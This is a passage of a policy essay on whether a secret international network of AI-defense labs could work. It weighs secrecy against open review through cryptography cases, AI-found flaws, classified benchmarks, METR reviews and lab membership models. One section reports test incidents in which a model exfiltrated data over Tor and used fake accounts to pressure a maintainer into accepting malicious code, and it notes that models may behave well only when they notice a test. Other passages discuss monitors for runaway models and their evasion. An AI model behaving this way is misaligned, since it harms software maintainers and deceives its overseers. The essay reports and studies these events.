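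The signatories want companies to test models before release and give outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would check compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. This body would resemble the global body that Bengio wants alongside his secret network. None of the signatories' proposals involves sharing secret research.

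Almost none of the countries with a leading AI company signed, so the signatories are mostly asking others to disclose information. Two signatories, Canada and Australia, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and might learn some of it anyway. A public reporting system is worth more to countries outside the alliance, such as Norway or Singapore. France published a separate statement on November 9, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which calls for AI that is both safe and "widely available to all". Broad availability would help countries without frontier companies, but it conflicts with the American practice of deciding who gets the most capable models first.

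### The United States and China

In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described a growing split between the two largest AI powers. After a summit in September, however, the US government announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month.

The incident channel is a sensible place to start because rivals have more reason to share incident reports than other safety information. But the public doesn't know whether officials have used the channel, or what they would have to report through it. An announcement is weak evidence that the channel works, since the missile-warning center that the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up in 2000 never opened.

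Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The public record doesn't show the two governments sharing any technical safety work.

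### What allies share, and how outsiders have reacted

Allies share findings and methods fairly freely, and they share model access when the companies and Washington allow it. There is no public evidence that they share countermeasure research. We can therefore learn little from these exchanges about how Bengio's network would work, because they mostly leave out its central product. In September, the American government was reluctant to let its closest intelligence partner test commercial models a few weeks early, so it would probably be much more reluctant to share a defensive AI built to outmatch those models. It quickly reversed its position after lobbying, so lobbying can overcome this reluctance, at least when the ally asks only to test.

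No outsider has visibly sped up in response to this sharing. An EU envoy has warned that Europe has only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The European AI Forum, an industry group, wants governments to triple public investment in European models and to check how far public authorities depend on foreign AI. Both are calls for Europe to build more, and neither shows that a government has acted because allies were sharing secrets.

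If anything in the 2026 record encourages other countries to build their own frontier models, it is probably the restrictions. Governments that depend on American models learned in June that Washington could cut them off without notice. After Suez, France similarly concluded that it could not rely on American protection, but it took years to build a bomb. Governments also take years to plan data centers and research programs, so a reaction to the events of 2026 might not be visible yet.

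Rivals' lack of alarm is also poor evidence that a secret network would be safe, because they have had little to react to. The institutes publish much of their work, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning publicly. The British-Canadian arrangement for sensitive reporting was less than two months old in early December, and its contents are meant to be secret. If allies have begun to share countermeasure research, the public might not find out for a long time, since Britain and the United States did not release the text of their 1946 intelligence agreement until 2010.

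## How secrecy helps and harms safety research

Scientists find mistakes in one another's work mainly by reading it, so keeping research secret does more harm than keeping the text of an intelligence agreement secret for 64 years, which harmed no one's research. The argument for secrecy despite this harm rests on three premises: attackers read what researchers publish, some defenses stop working once attackers know about them, and spillover from defensive work should not reach careless developers. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the best field for testing these premises because open and secret researchers have worked on the same problems there for half a century. AI models are now used on those problems too.

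### Testing the premises

Attackers read the literature, and AI models can read far more of it than people can. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a flaw in a new digital signature scheme, it started with an extensive review of published work, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Developers also train new models on published papers, so a future runaway AI may have been trained on papers about how to catch one.

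A secret lab would have trouble keeping its work from AI too. Frontier companies increasingly use AI to do their research, and a lab that had to stay ahead of them could hardly avoid doing the same, which would give its models access to its secrets. Classification keeps documents from people without clearance, but it doesn't protect against a rogue AI already working inside the lab.

Whether a defense survives publication depends on which part of it has to stay secret. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A key is short and easy to change, while a whole design can take years to replace. Good modern ciphers meet this standard, but many AI defenses do not. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new methods for protecting image-recognition systems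 from deliberately misleading pictures. They used their knowledge of how each method worked to defeat six completely and a seventh partly. This suggests that publishing a defense can help attackers. But the inventors had tested their methods and believed they worked, and if they had kept them secret, they might not have learned otherwise until a real attacker broke them.

Secrecy stops useful discoveries from spreading, though for very different lengths of time. Between 1970 and 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ had made little use of them and did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. IBM and the NSA knew about it by 1974, but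 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did not publish it until 1990. In the meantime, designers elsewhere could not guard against it, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was very weak against it.

One discovery therefore stayed secret for about four years and the other for about 16, and probably no one could have predicted which would last longer. Sixteen years would matter a great deal in an AI race. But the secrecy also harmed the public both times, because people got a useful tool late in one case and relied on weak ciphers in the other.

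### How governments set encryption standards

In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard, an IBM cipher that the NSA had reviewed in private. The NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal tables but pressed for a 48-bit key before settling for 56 bits. A shorter key makes a cipher easier to break by trying every key. Outsiders could see the tables but not the reasons for their design, and many suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them, though it had helped make them stronger. They were right to worry about the key's length. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

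The replacement came from an open contest. In 1997 NIST, the American standards agency, invited designs from anywhere in the world, and it accepted 15. The entrants attacked one another's ciphers in public. Cryptographers in the audience broke Deutsche Telekom's Magenta at the conference where its designers presented it. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

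The NSA, which employs many cryptographers, later approved AES for top-secret information. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack AES in 2026, the model made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only against a weakened version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. Even that attack requires an impossible amount of data.

Intelligence agencies have also weakened standards on purpose. The best-known case is probably Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST adopted in 2006 at the NSA's urging. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody can guess. This generator used two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking the two. Anyone with that number could predict all later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the standard until after Edward Snowden's documents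 appeared in 2013. By then, intruders had changed one of the constants in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, apparently so they could predict the output themselves.

Researchers who openly reviewed Dual_EC_DRBG quickly warned about it, but they could not make NIST act. The case also matters for Bengio's labs because they would work closely with agencies that attack foreign computers as well as defend their own. If only the NSA reviewed a shared defense, the other members could not tell whether the agency had made it stronger or weaker.

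### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. The team entered it in a contest that NIST opened in 2022. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, which had by then survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

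HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until Mythos Preview found one. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but restoring their original margin of safety would require doubling the key length, which would remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

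The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person running it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Two copies of the model worked on the crucial idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

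HAWK is evidence that review by many experts is not enough reason to trust a design. An important clue had been published, but no reviewer had fully pursued it. A hostile government with a comparable model could have worked from the same papers and kept its findings secret until HAWK was widely adopted.

But if HAWK had been secret, the flaw would still have existed and fewer people could have found it. A company with no part in designing HAWK could not have tested it. Open review caught the problem before anyone depended on the scheme, which is the purpose of such contests. An earlier NIST contest had a late failure too, when researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic also released code that runs its attack so that others could check the result, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) assessed it the next day.

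The HAWK case does make timing a concern, because open review protects people only if friendly readers find a flaw before hostile ones do. In July 2026 the strongest model available for that work was unreleased, and the company that owned it told the designers about the flaw. Publishing a design would be riskier if people who meant to exploit it had the strongest models. The risk would be much greater for a defense already in use than for one that is still a candidate.

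### The encryption warning of December 2026

That situation arose in part a few months later. On December 2, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not describe the discoveries. The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA used stronger language than the joint statement did, as The Korea Herald reports in *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

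The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". This is the clearest public example of allies secretly sharing a security discovery that came from AI companies, and it looks much like originator control.

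Anthropic had handled other cryptographic results differently that same week. On November 30 it published research on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Within two days the NCSC was advising organizations to keep to their existing timetables, as Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports. Together with HAWK, these cases show three ways of handling a flaw that an AI has found:

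| Finding | Who saw it first | What the public received | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | The designers, some academics, the US government and industry | The full paper and working code | The designers withdrew HAWK |
| Lattice cryptography, November | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The full results | Outside experts could check the danger |
| Encryption in use, December | American agencies and their British partner | A warning | The public had to take the agencies' word |

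Secrecy is easier to justify in the December case than in the other two. People were using the affected encryption, and publishing an attack before they could replace it might have helped thieves and foreign spies more than it helped users. Whitehouse expected the discovery to remain "the domain of national security" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. If that was right, publication might have put the attack within many more people's reach.

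The warning also let people take some useful action without knowing the details, much as Niels Bohr had wanted the Allies to reveal that their bomb project existed but not its designs. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it did not approve for government use, but did not say that any of them had failed. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warned that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to and they needed to keep pace. An organization that can switch encryption methods is safer whatever the secret flaw turns out to be.

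Secrecy also does harm. A bank cannot judge for itself whether to spend money now or wait until 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. Independent cryptographers cannot look for a repair or check whether related methods have the same weakness. Foreign governments have reason for alarm, because the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, now knows about a weakness that it will not describe.

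The agency has lost control of such a secret before. It used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft, and in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals.

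### The classified benchmark

The White House has not published its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills, and the benchmark used to decide whether those skills are advanced enough to count is classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Under the framework, developers can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

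The best defense of this secrecy is that detailed hacking tests could show criminals how to build or improve an attacking AI. According to a column in Semafor, the framework's practical purpose is also to give the government a head start on new hacking skills, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret.

Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the public can't scrutinize the benchmarks or see who is shaping them. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller developers may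 not know when the rules apply to them, and a hospital buying a tested model will not know what counted as a pass.

On August 3 five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, of how the government would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. There is a case for keeping the test questions and perhaps the scoring details secret, but not the procedure, since knowing it would not help anyone hack a computer. The Information reported that as of early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

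### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about whether the company's models were likely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the report's internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

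The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much worse. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says that none of its own conclusions changed during the process. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have had too much confidence in the company's monitoring.

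On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, Japan's Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The greater access made this report harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, mark where Anthropic had redacted something, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

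METR's judgment mattered because the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone. The public version said AI was significantly speeding up research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup at just under twofold and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Both versions could be accurate, but they would leave readers with different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

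In November a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. The company replied on December 4 that it could not supply the full report or the missing information because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The concern about speeding up other developers may well be sincere, but it supports the same redactions that a company would want for business reasons, and the committee cannot tell which reason led to them.

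### The British institute's own accident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published far more about a failure of its own. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

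AISI disclosed all this a week later in its *Incident Report* and acknowledged that its own test design had partly enabled the behavior. It had left internet access on, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is, and had switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking. Other testers could read about the mistake and check their own systems.

On October 23 the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such attacks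 as important evidence of a problem even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

The two investigations disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that better training may have improved the models, or they may have been better at noticing a test. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could be dangerous in use. Because both parties published, outsiders know the question is open.

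Publication seems to have helped attackers very little, because the tactic was already known. Fake accounts had pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of software, before someone planted a back door in it in 2024. However, the institute was reporting misconduct by other organizations' models, and one of Bengio's labs would be more tempted to classify a report that its own defensive AI had escaped.

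### What a closed lab loses

A lab finds fewer mistakes when fewer people read its work. If each reviewer independently had a 2 percent chance of noticing a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of n reviewers would find it would be 1 − 0.98^n, or about 10 percent for five cleared reviewers and 87 percent for a hundred outsiders. Real reviewers are not independent, because they learned from the same textbooks and share blind spots. This may be why two years of open review missed the attack on HAWK. Openness helps as much by attracting different kinds of reviewers as by attracting more of them.

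AI reduces this harm. A closed lab can now buy a very capable AI reviewer for about $100,000, and the reviewer does not need a career or a publication record. But someone has to check its findings. Mythos Preview took a week to find its improved attack on the weakened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, and experts would presumably have been faster, but a closed lab may have few experts with clearance. A lab that defends against rogue AI also has a special reason not to let AI alone approve its defenses.

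Secrecy leads people to repeat one another's work, as academics did when they reinvented GCHQ's public-key encryption. Sharing among the labs in a network would prevent some of this, but outside researchers would still spend years on methods the labs had already found not to work, because the labs could not warn them without revealing secret information.

Clearance rules also make hiring harder. In 1940 they kept Otto Frisch out of secret radar work because he was officially an enemy alien in Britain, which left him free to calculate with Rudolf Peierls how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. AI research depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about as many top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China as in the United States. Some researchers who could get clearance would turn down a job in which they could not publish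 or easily prove to their next employer what they had done.

Secrecy can let errors persist by keeping people from learning what they need to know to notice them. During the Second World War, workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were handling or that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw that they were storing it dangerously. General Groves's security rules would have kept the plant's staff from learning why, and Richard Feynman recalled that Los Alamos had to insist on telling them. An AI lab that hid a model's abilities from the people maintaining its computers could likewise leave them unable to recognize dangerous mistakes.

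### Between open and secret

Delayed release suits discoveries that others will probably make soon. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July, which gave them time to check it and decide what to do. A lab could set the release date when it makes the discovery and require a new decision, with written reasons, to postpone it. The delay has worked if, by the release date, owners have repaired most of the affected systems and nobody has attacked them. If outsiders publish the same discovery after two weeks, a year's delay gains little. A lab that postpones most of its releases is in effect keeping them secret permanently, and a yearly count of postponements would show this even if their subjects stayed classified.

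Cleared outside reviewers can examine secret work, but their usefulness depends on how much of it they are allowed to see. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher while letting police recover the key. The government allowed five outside cryptographers to study the cipher, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. The next year Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the system around the cipher. Users could defeat the police access by trying at most about 65,000 values of a short checksum.

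METR's recent reviews have had a wider scope and at least some influence. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. It expected the company to revise the public version. A network could test its reviewers more directly by planting known flaws in the material and counting how many the reviewers found. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the report was declassified, outsiders could confirm that the text was unchanged and see whether the reviewers' public summary had been fair.

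Labs could also publish their detection methods but not the specific signatures they look for, following Kerckhoffs's advice to let the enemy know the design and keep only the key secret. For example, a lab would explain how it trains a monitor to recognize a runaway model but not reveal which traces the current monitor looks for. The same division would suit the American benchmark, whose rules could be public while its test questions stayed secret. This works only if the secret part is easy to replace and the defense still holds when an attacker understands the rest. Most of the image defenses collapsed in 2018 when attackers understood how they worked.

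An experiment could settle this for a particular defense. Three teams of testers, with equally capable AI models, would try to evade the same monitor. The first would know nothing about the monitor, the second would know its method, and the third would know both the method and the signatures. If they succeeded in, say, 5, 8 and 60 percent of attempts, the lab could publish the method with little added risk but should keep the signatures secret. If they succeeded in 5, 55 and 60 percent, the lab would have to keep the method itself secret and should look for a better one. The lab would have to repeat the experiment whenever a stronger model appeared, since that model might work out the signatures from the method alone.

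## Who could join, and how the labs would have to be run

Choosing members is as important as deciding what to publish, because a network can only keep something secret if every member that receives it can. A candidate has to be able to keep secrets and contribute something the others lack, such as AI models, computing power, researchers, or networks on which to run the defenses. It also has to stay when its government changes, because the other members cannot take back what they have already shared. Members should also consider whether leaving a candidate out would alarm it enough to make the race worse. This often conflicts with the need for secrecy, since the countries that exclusion would alarm most are the ones that members trust least.

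### The candidates

The United States and Britain could start soonest. They have shared atomic weapons secrets since 1958 and intelligence from intercepted messages for even longer, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models. But a network of just these two countries would leave nearly all the power with Washington, which interrupted British access to new models in September 2026. Bengio wants labs in several countries so that if one fails, the others can counterbalance it. Britain could not do that to the United States, since even its best-known AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

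Adding the other three Five Eyes countries would take few new procedures, since all five already handle one another's secrets under common rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects Canada to contribute skilled researchers and cheap electricity to an American-led partnership. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no frontier AI companies and do not make the chips that frontier AI needs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders of the project. Washington would find these four countries harder to ignore because the chip industry depends on them.

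The Five Eyes would also worry outsiders more than a new group would. The alliance exists to intercept other countries' communications, so Chinese officials would have trouble believing that labs run under its rules did only defensive work.

Other proposals leave out the United States. In The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, Bengio urges Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies so that it is not dominated by the United States, China and their technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites the aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent. Distrust of Washington is part of the appeal of such proposals. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers privately fear the United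 States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

Such a group would frighten China less, and no single election could ruin it, but it would lack frontier models. Even without them, it could protect its members' own computers, though it could not outmatch a rogue AI built on the best American research. Belfield also doubts that the group could withstand American pressure, because its East Asian members rely on the United States for their defense. He thinks the allies could use the threat of a separate project mainly to bargain for a proper place in an American one.

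The European Union has money, a common AI law and its own rules for classified documents. One member, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But EU treaties leave national security to each government, so the EU cannot order a member state to share a secret, and the 27 governments disagree about Russia and China. It would make more sense for a few EU countries to join the labs. The EU as a whole could then help install finished defenses in all 27 countries without telling every government how the defenses worked.

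The network would need AI companies because they own the models, but they would make poor members. On the five-level RAND scale of computer security that Belfield cites, no AI company had reached level three in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a hostile state would take a higher one. A company would also have a conflict of interest if the runaway model were its own, because it would know the most about the model and have the most to lose from an honest account. Companies would fit better as contractors, the role Forethought gives them.

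### Whether to admit only democracies

Bengio argues for excluding authoritarian governments partly because a dictator whom nobody dares to contradict can be confidently wrong. He compares such a ruler to a machine-learning system that can make the same mistake because it uses only one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to a system that accounts for every plausible interpretation.

This is an analogy rather than evidence, and secrecy weakens it. Democracies correct their mistakes partly because journalists, judges and opposition politicians can criticize them, but few of those critics would have clearance to see what the labs did. Bengio would admit democracies because of this advantage, and a democratic government running a classified lab would lose some of it.

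His argument about abuse of power is stronger. Software that finds a hidden AI on other people's computers could probably find a dissident's hidden files too, and little would stop a government without independent courts from using it that way.

A member could also stop being a democracy. Bengio plans for this by giving the other members comparable AI power, but he does not say who would decide that a member no longer qualified. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which founded the particle physics laboratory CERN, lets member states expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. A network could adopt a similar rule based on observable signs, such as whether courts still overrule the government and whether legislators with clearance can still inspect the lab.

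China is the hardest case. It is the second-largest AI power, so a rogue AI could easily start there or hide on Chinese computers that the network could not search. Excluding it would also cause the most alarm. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. It tentatively prefers the coalition because a UN project would be less feasible and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian countries. Forethought leaves Taiwan off its list of founders to make it easier for China to join later. This is a large sacrifice, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

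Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of spying. Partial membership also carries risks. In 2003 China agreed to invest €200 million in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. The Europeans later denied China access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments, and China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou. China had started BeiDou before it joined Galileo, so the exclusion was at most part of the reason. Still, it seems safer to offer a country a small role that members are willing to honor than a large one that they later withdraw.

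China could take part in work that does not depend on secrets, such as research on verification. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that all countries benefit when everyone adopts the same verification technology. The precedents it cites include a network of more than 330 stations that detect nuclear explosions. The organization that oversees the network has 187 member states, including China.

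Bengio's position has become harder to reconcile with a closed group of states. He told the Security Council, "Decisions that affect us all should be made by us all." Democracies could hold the secrets while a worldwide body set the rules, roughly as he proposed in 2023, but that body would be regulating labs it could not enter.

### The cost of size

If each member's yearly risk of a serious leak is again 2 percent, purely for illustration, and independent of the others', the group's risk grows with its size as follows:

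| Group | Members | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 2 | 4% | 33% |
| Five Eyes | 5 | 9.6% | 64% |
| Forethought's founders | 9 | 17% | 84% |
| A large group of democracies | 20 | 33% | 98% |
| European Union | 27 | 42% | 99.6% |

Even five careful members should expect a leak within a decade, so the network should avoid relying on any secret that has to last that long.

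Real leaks are not independent. If all the labs used the same software, one flaw could expose them all at once. As long as each member's own risk stayed at 2 percent, shared weaknesses would make a leak in any given year less likely, because members' leaks would tend to happen in the same years. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, twenty members together have the same 2 percent risk as one. But all twenty would lose their secrets at the same time, which is the kind of single failure that Bengio wants to avoid.

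Assuming equal risks is misleading too, because spies look for the weakest member. Suppose nineteen members each have a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year and the twentieth has a 20 percent chance. The average is still about 2 percent, and the group's risk is 34 percent a year, almost the same as in the table. Expelling the careless member would cut that to 17 percent, while expelling one of twenty equally careful members would only cut the risk from 33 to 32 percent. Strict entry requirements therefore matter more than a limit on the number of members.

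Members also do not need to know how every defense works. If twenty countries used the network's defenses but only five knew how a particular one worked, the yearly risk for that method would be close to 9.6 percent.

### How other joint institutions work

Governments have pooled research under very different rules. INTELSAT, which appears in the table with CERN, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

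| Institution | Secrecy | Who decides | Who pays | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Publishes its results | Members, with one vote each | Members, according to national income | Notice, effective at the end of the next financial year |
| INTELSAT, 1964–1973 | Shared technical data with members, but launch technology stayed American | Members, with votes based on use | Members, who earned a return | A promised renegotiation |
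| NATO research | Runs open and classified projects | Members, unanimously | Each country, for its own researchers | Projects last three years at most |
| Belfield's plan | Strict, under American security agencies | The United States, after consulting allies | Governments and companies | Allies may withdraw |

CERN is a poor model for secret work, though people often propose a "CERN for AI". Its convention forbids military research and requires CERN to publish its results. The convention also lets members withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security. That exception matters little in particle physics, but in a secret network it would cover nearly everything worth sharing. CERN's rule on staff independence would still suit Bengio's labs well. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and the governments promise not to try to influence them.

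INTELSAT is more useful as an example of how a dominant country can share control. Under the 1964 rules, described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent however many countries joined later. It could settle ordinary questions alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent of the votes, so it needed some European support. For a few of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

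INTELSAT members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to inventions and technical data. Knowledge of how to build and run ground stations spread widely, and even the Soviet Union used INTELSAT stations by 1979. Rocket technology did not spread as widely because it can also be used to carry nuclear warheads. Until 1983, all of INTELSAT's satellites were launched from Florida.

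An AI network could likewise offer many countries a service that detects rogue AIs, while only a few labs worked on AIs that hunt them. The satellite case also shows the drawback of this arrangement. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German communications satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT. France then pushed for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. By then INTELSAT's members had capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent.

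NATO's research program is less ambitious. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* describes nearly 400 activities involving about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. By 2026 the number of activities had passed 450, according to Tampere University's *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*. A project needs the support of at least four countries and the unanimous approval of a technical committee. It is then approved unless a board of senior officials objects within two weeks.

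Some of NATO's research teams do classified work. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2021 CPoW Report* says pandemic travel restrictions greatly affected them, presumably because they could not hold secret discussions over ordinary video calls. A network like NATO's would be easy to start, and a country could join research on detecting runaway models without joining research on attacking them. But NATO's projects mostly produce reports, meetings and demonstrations, and an AI defense would need a permanent staff to operate and update it.

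Belfield's plan is for building frontier AI, not defending against it, but it is the most detailed of the four on how allies would work together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, which the United States led and its allies helped to fund. Countries joined at one of three levels, which determined how much technology they received and how soon. In the AI version, the computers would be in the United States, American agencies would handle security, and Washington would make the final decisions. Allies would have influence because they could object and, if ignored, leave.

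Belfield argues that including allies would also reassure rivals, because an American president could not easily persuade several governments in secret to support a surprise attack. This argument holds only if the allies can see what the computers are doing, and under his plan the Americans would run them. An ally's threat to leave is also weaker than it looks, because the ally could stop sending money and chip-making equipment, but the United States would keep the models the ally had already helped to build.

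Forethought tries to solve this problem with hardware. Half the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut the centers down. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

These safeguards would work less well for a defensive AI. Six governments could not hold a vote in the few minutes after a rogue AI began to spread, so they would have to agree beforehand on the conditions for using the defense. The switches would also be a weakness, because if any single leader could use one, a rogue AI could turn off the defense by tricking or hacking only one of nine governments.

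### Clearances and independence

A government that grants clearances can also withdraw them, and it could use that power against a lab director it disliked. In 1954 the United States withdrew the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Officials cited his past ties to Communists, but they also held his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

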